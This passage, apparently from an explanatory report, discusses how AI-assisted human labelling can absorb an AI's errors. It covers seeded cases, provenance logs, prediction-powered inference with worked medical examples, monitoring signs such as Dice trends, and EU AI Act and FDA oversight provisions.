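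Adding seeds more often gives faster results but can change how people read. FDA calls this context bias, which can arise when disease is much more common in a test than in practice. Radiologists find cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer. Seeding one cancer per 100 examinations would raise the number of cancers in a reader's work to about 16 per 1,000. Readers might become more alert, which is good for patients but makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to how well they read without seeds.

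Reviewers may also recognise the seeds as tests, perhaps from an old date or a scanner the hospital no longer uses. If they recognise 30 percent of the seeds and catch all of those errors, but catch only half of the others, their score will be 65 percent instead of 50. Obvious planted errors also inflate the score, even when nobody recognises them as tests, so the seeds should resemble mistakes the AI actually makes. That makes them harder than everyday work, so their results shouldn't be used to estimate everyday accuracy.

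### Recording what each annotator saw

Many organisations save a label with the name of the person who approved it. A later developer can't tell from this whether the person judged the item alone or accepted an AI's proposal. A fuller record, often called the label's *provenance*, includes the AI version, the marks it displayed, the time the annotator opened them, and the annotator's first and final answers. For example, a log in PathologyWatch's viewer could show whether the pathologist opened the AI's overlay before or after choosing a diagnosis.

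Such a record lets analysts separate blind labels from assisted ones and trace the effects of a fault discovered later in one version of the AI, though it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It has to cover every label, because people can't reliably reconstruct months later what was on their screens. Even a complete log can't show whether someone looked at an open overlay or asked a chatbot on their phone.

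Research papers often leave out basic information about labelling. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of research on AI in higher education in which 51.5 percent of articles gave no reliability measure or coding protocol. They want researchers to report the annotators' expertise, how the labelling rules developed and how the team settled disagreements. Researchers could easily also report which annotators saw AI output.

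Developers can use the record to leave assisted labels out of training or give them less weight. Suppose they have 250 blind labels and 750 assisted ones, and the AI's judgement has a weight of 0.8 in the assisted labels.

| Treatment of the assisted labels | AI's weight in the training data | Equivalent number of equally weighted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Count them fully | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| Count each as a third of a label | 0.4 | 750 |
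| Leave them out | 0 | 250 |

The last column is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It shows the drawback of reducing the AI's influence, which is that the next model depends more on fewer labels and so is more affected by their random errors. In the earlier retraining example, the AI's excess would settle at 5, 3.3 and 2 points respectively. Giving assisted labels less weight is a reasonable compromise when blind ones are scarce. The best weight depends on how often annotators copy the AI's mistakes, which developers can learn only from blind labels or seeded cases.

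Another approach would be to keep only the labels that people corrected, since a correction shows that the annotator did more than click "accept". But the next model's training set would then contain mostly cases the old model got wrong, with few examples of what it did well and none of the errors that annotators overlooked.

### Waiting for outcomes from outside the pipeline

Some evidence about whether a label is correct comes from events that neither the annotator nor the AI controls, such as a cancer that appears a year after a normal mammogram. Thomas and colleagues recommend similar checks in education. Researchers can test whether labels predict the outcome they should, and whether a tutoring system trained on them helps students learn more than a reasonable alternative does. These tests can expose errors that all the annotators share.

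But outcomes arrive slowly and are often rare. A clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers over the following two years, at the rate found with ordinary double reading in the Swedish MASAI trial. Chance alone could easily produce 10 or 26. If the clinic's AI caused a 25 percent rise, to about 22, the clinic couldn't distinguish that from bad luck without pooling its results with those of many other clinics.

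Outcomes can also be incomplete. The FDA warns of verification bias, which arises when a study includes only patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Reports of software failures have a similar problem. In the earlier example of the shop's delivery charge, customers wrongly charged might complain, but few would have reported an error that wrongly gave them free delivery.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

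An organisation may have 100,000 AI labels and only 1,000 blind human ones. *Prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the basic version, using the example of an AI that rates a large number of answers and experts who rate a few:

estimate = average AI label on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the small set

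The first part is precise but may be biased. The second part measures the bias on items for which both labels are available.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its archived skin slides show basal cell carcinoma. Its AI finds carcinoma in 24 percent of 100,000 slides. Pathologists then label another 1,000 random slides without seeing the AI's output, and the AI labels the same slides:

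| | AI finds carcinoma | AI finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists find carcinoma | 185 | 15 | 200 |
| Pathologists find none | 45 | 755 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

On these slides, the AI finds carcinoma in 23 percent and the pathologists in 20 percent. The AI's figure is 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the archive is 24 − 3 = 21 percent. Its margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

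1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 1,000 + variance of the AI's labels / 100,000)

The two variances are 0.0591 and 0.1824, which give a precision of 1.5 percentage points. Without the AI, the hospital would need about 2,700 blind labels to get the same precision.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 24.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Blind labels alone | 20.0% | ±2.5 points |
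| Both, with the basic method | 21.0% | ±1.5 points |
| Both, but the pathologists saw the AI's labels | 23.0% | ±0.9 points |

The last row assumes that pathologists who see the AI's labels accept two thirds of the errors they would otherwise have corrected. The measured bias falls from 3 points to 1, so most of the AI's error stays in the estimate. The margin of error also shrinks, because the human and AI labels differ less. The hospital would be more confident in a less accurate estimate and could not tell from the calculation that anything was wrong.

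*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the method also requires both sets to be drawn at random from the same population and the AI's training to be independent of both. If the developers had trained the AI on the 1,000 blind labels, it would match them closely, the correction would be near zero, and the estimate would stay near 24 percent. A correction measured at one hospital may also be wrong for another with different patients or scanners.

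An inaccurate AI can make the basic method less precise than ignoring the AI. Suppose 1 percent of posts break a rule, and an AI flags 4 percent of posts, including half of the real violations. The basic method's margin of error would be twice as wide as with the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that avoids this by multiplying every AI label in the formula by a weight λ. A λ of 1 gives the basic method, and a λ of 0 ignores the AI. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the AI is biased.

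In the skin example, the best λ is about 0.78, and the result is 20.8 percent with a margin of 1.4 points. In the moderation example, the best λ is 0.12, and the margin is only 3 percent narrower than without the AI. That small gain fits the warning in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) that gains from the tuned method are often small in practice.

When AI labels are plentiful, the tuned method needs roughly 1 − r² times as many human labels as the ordinary method, where r is the correlation between the human and AI labels. That comes to about a third as many for the skin slides and 94 percent for the posts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the sample size. They give the same sample size as the ordinary method when the AI's predictions contain no useful information.

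Researchers have mainly applied these methods to surveys in which models simulate people's answers, and to evaluating AI systems. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) extends them to many related estimates at once, and notes that much of the mathematics already existed in survey sampling. A hospital or moderation company could use them to estimate how common a disease or a violation is. But they correct the average without showing which of the 100,000 labels are wrong, so a model trained on those labels would still learn to repeat the AI's mistakes.

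### Warning signs in routine monitoring

Untouched samples and seeded cases take time, so organisations also need signs they can watch every week. *ESR Essentials* (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), which gives recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals that use AI to outline organs or tumours to track how closely its outlines match the final ones and how long radiologists spend adjusting them. If the match improves and the adjustment time falls while the model stays the same, automation bias may be the cause. An unchanged model can't have become better at outlining, so the change must come from the radiologists or the scans.

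The usual measure of the match is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of the AI's outline + volume of the final outline)

Neither sign proves that radiologists are deferring to the AI. The match may improve because the hospital bought a better scanner or now sees simpler cases. Adjustment time may fall because people have learned the software or stopped making tiny corrections that don't affect treatment. If the hospital has updated the model, both changes may be what its developers wanted. Chupetlovska and colleagues describe how retraining on corrected outlines gradually reduces manual work. If a chart mixes model versions, readers can't tell that improvement from growing deference.

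The hospital can investigate by having radiologists outline a random set of scans without the AI. Suppose the Dice coefficient between the AI's outlines and the assisted outlines has risen from 0.88 to 0.94. If the AI's agreement with the unassisted outlines has risen by a similar amount, the scans have probably become easier. If that agreement is still 0.88, radiologists are probably accepting outlines they would once have changed, though an expert would have to judge whether those changes mattered.

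Steady figures aren't reassuring either, because a team that accepted nearly everything from the first day would show no trend. The Dice coefficient can also hide a serious omission. If the AI correctly outlines a tumour of 100 cubic centimetres but misses one of 2 cubic centimetres, it scores 0.99 when the radiologist adds the second tumour and 1 when the radiologist overlooks it too.

Other signs are available from the same records, and each also has an innocent explanation:

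| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels shift on the day of an AI update | Reviewers are following the AI | The new version helps them find real cases |
| The AI scores much better on assisted labels than on blind ones | Assisted labels contain its mistakes | The blind labels contain more human error |
| Reviewers overrule the AI less when the queue is long | They are saving effort | Long queues contain more routine cases |
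| Agreement between reviewers rises only on assisted items | They are copying the same suggestions | The suggestions remind them of the rules |

A shift on the day of an update is probably the most useful of these, because the mix of patients or posts seldom changes overnight. An organisation can make it more informative by giving the new version to a random half of its reviewers first. If only their labels change, the update is the likely cause, and blind labels can then show whether their labels improved.

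### Do the rules require independent checks?

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to overrule the system and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. Doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after seeing wrong suggestions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

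Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement can be waived under national or EU law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is considered disproportionate.

The word "separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't simply endorse the first one's answer, though the article doesn't say that the first answer must be hidden. Both people are checking a match that the system has already proposed, so their verification isn't independent of the AI. A face recognition system's false matches are likely to be people who look alike, so two careful verifiers could make the same mistake. A more independent check would show each verifier several similar faces without revealing which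 one the system had chosen.

Article 15 deals with the other half of circular reliance. The April 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article calls these feedback loops and requires suitable countermeasures, but doesn't specify blind labels or any other method. It is also debatable whether the requirement covers a model that stays fixed in use while its developers train a replacement on users' corrections, which is how most of the loops described earlier work.

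None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply are still unfinished.

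In the United States, FDA's guidance on detection software is more specific about reference standards but is not binding. It allows a company to base the correct answers on a biopsy, later examinations, clinicians' judgement or another device's output. The clinicians who set the answers should not also be readers in the study. In companion guidance, FDA explains that this overlap would bias the results. There it also recommends finalizing the method for setting the answers before the evaluation begins and keeping test data separate from training data.

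Using different people prevents readers from grading themselves, but both groups could still have seen the same AI output. Under the guidance, companies should report the number of clinicians and their qualifications, experience, instructions, criteria and sources of clinical information. That list doesn't explicitly include whether the clinicians saw the software's marks.

| Provision | Requires or recommends people? | Requires or recommends independence from the AI? |
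|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | Yes | No, only awareness of over-reliance |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Yes, at least two | No, they check the system's own match |
| AI Act, Article 15, feedback loops | No | Not by name, though blind labels could help a provider comply |
| FDA guidance on reference standards | No, a laboratory test can serve | Partly, through separate test data and separate study readers |

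An American regulation for software that analyses certain medical images, including mammograms, comes closest to a binding requirement for unaided reading. The software's makers must show that it improves readers' performance, which normally means comparing reads with and without it. They make this comparison before the software goes on sale, so it can't show how much readers will rely on the software after years of use.
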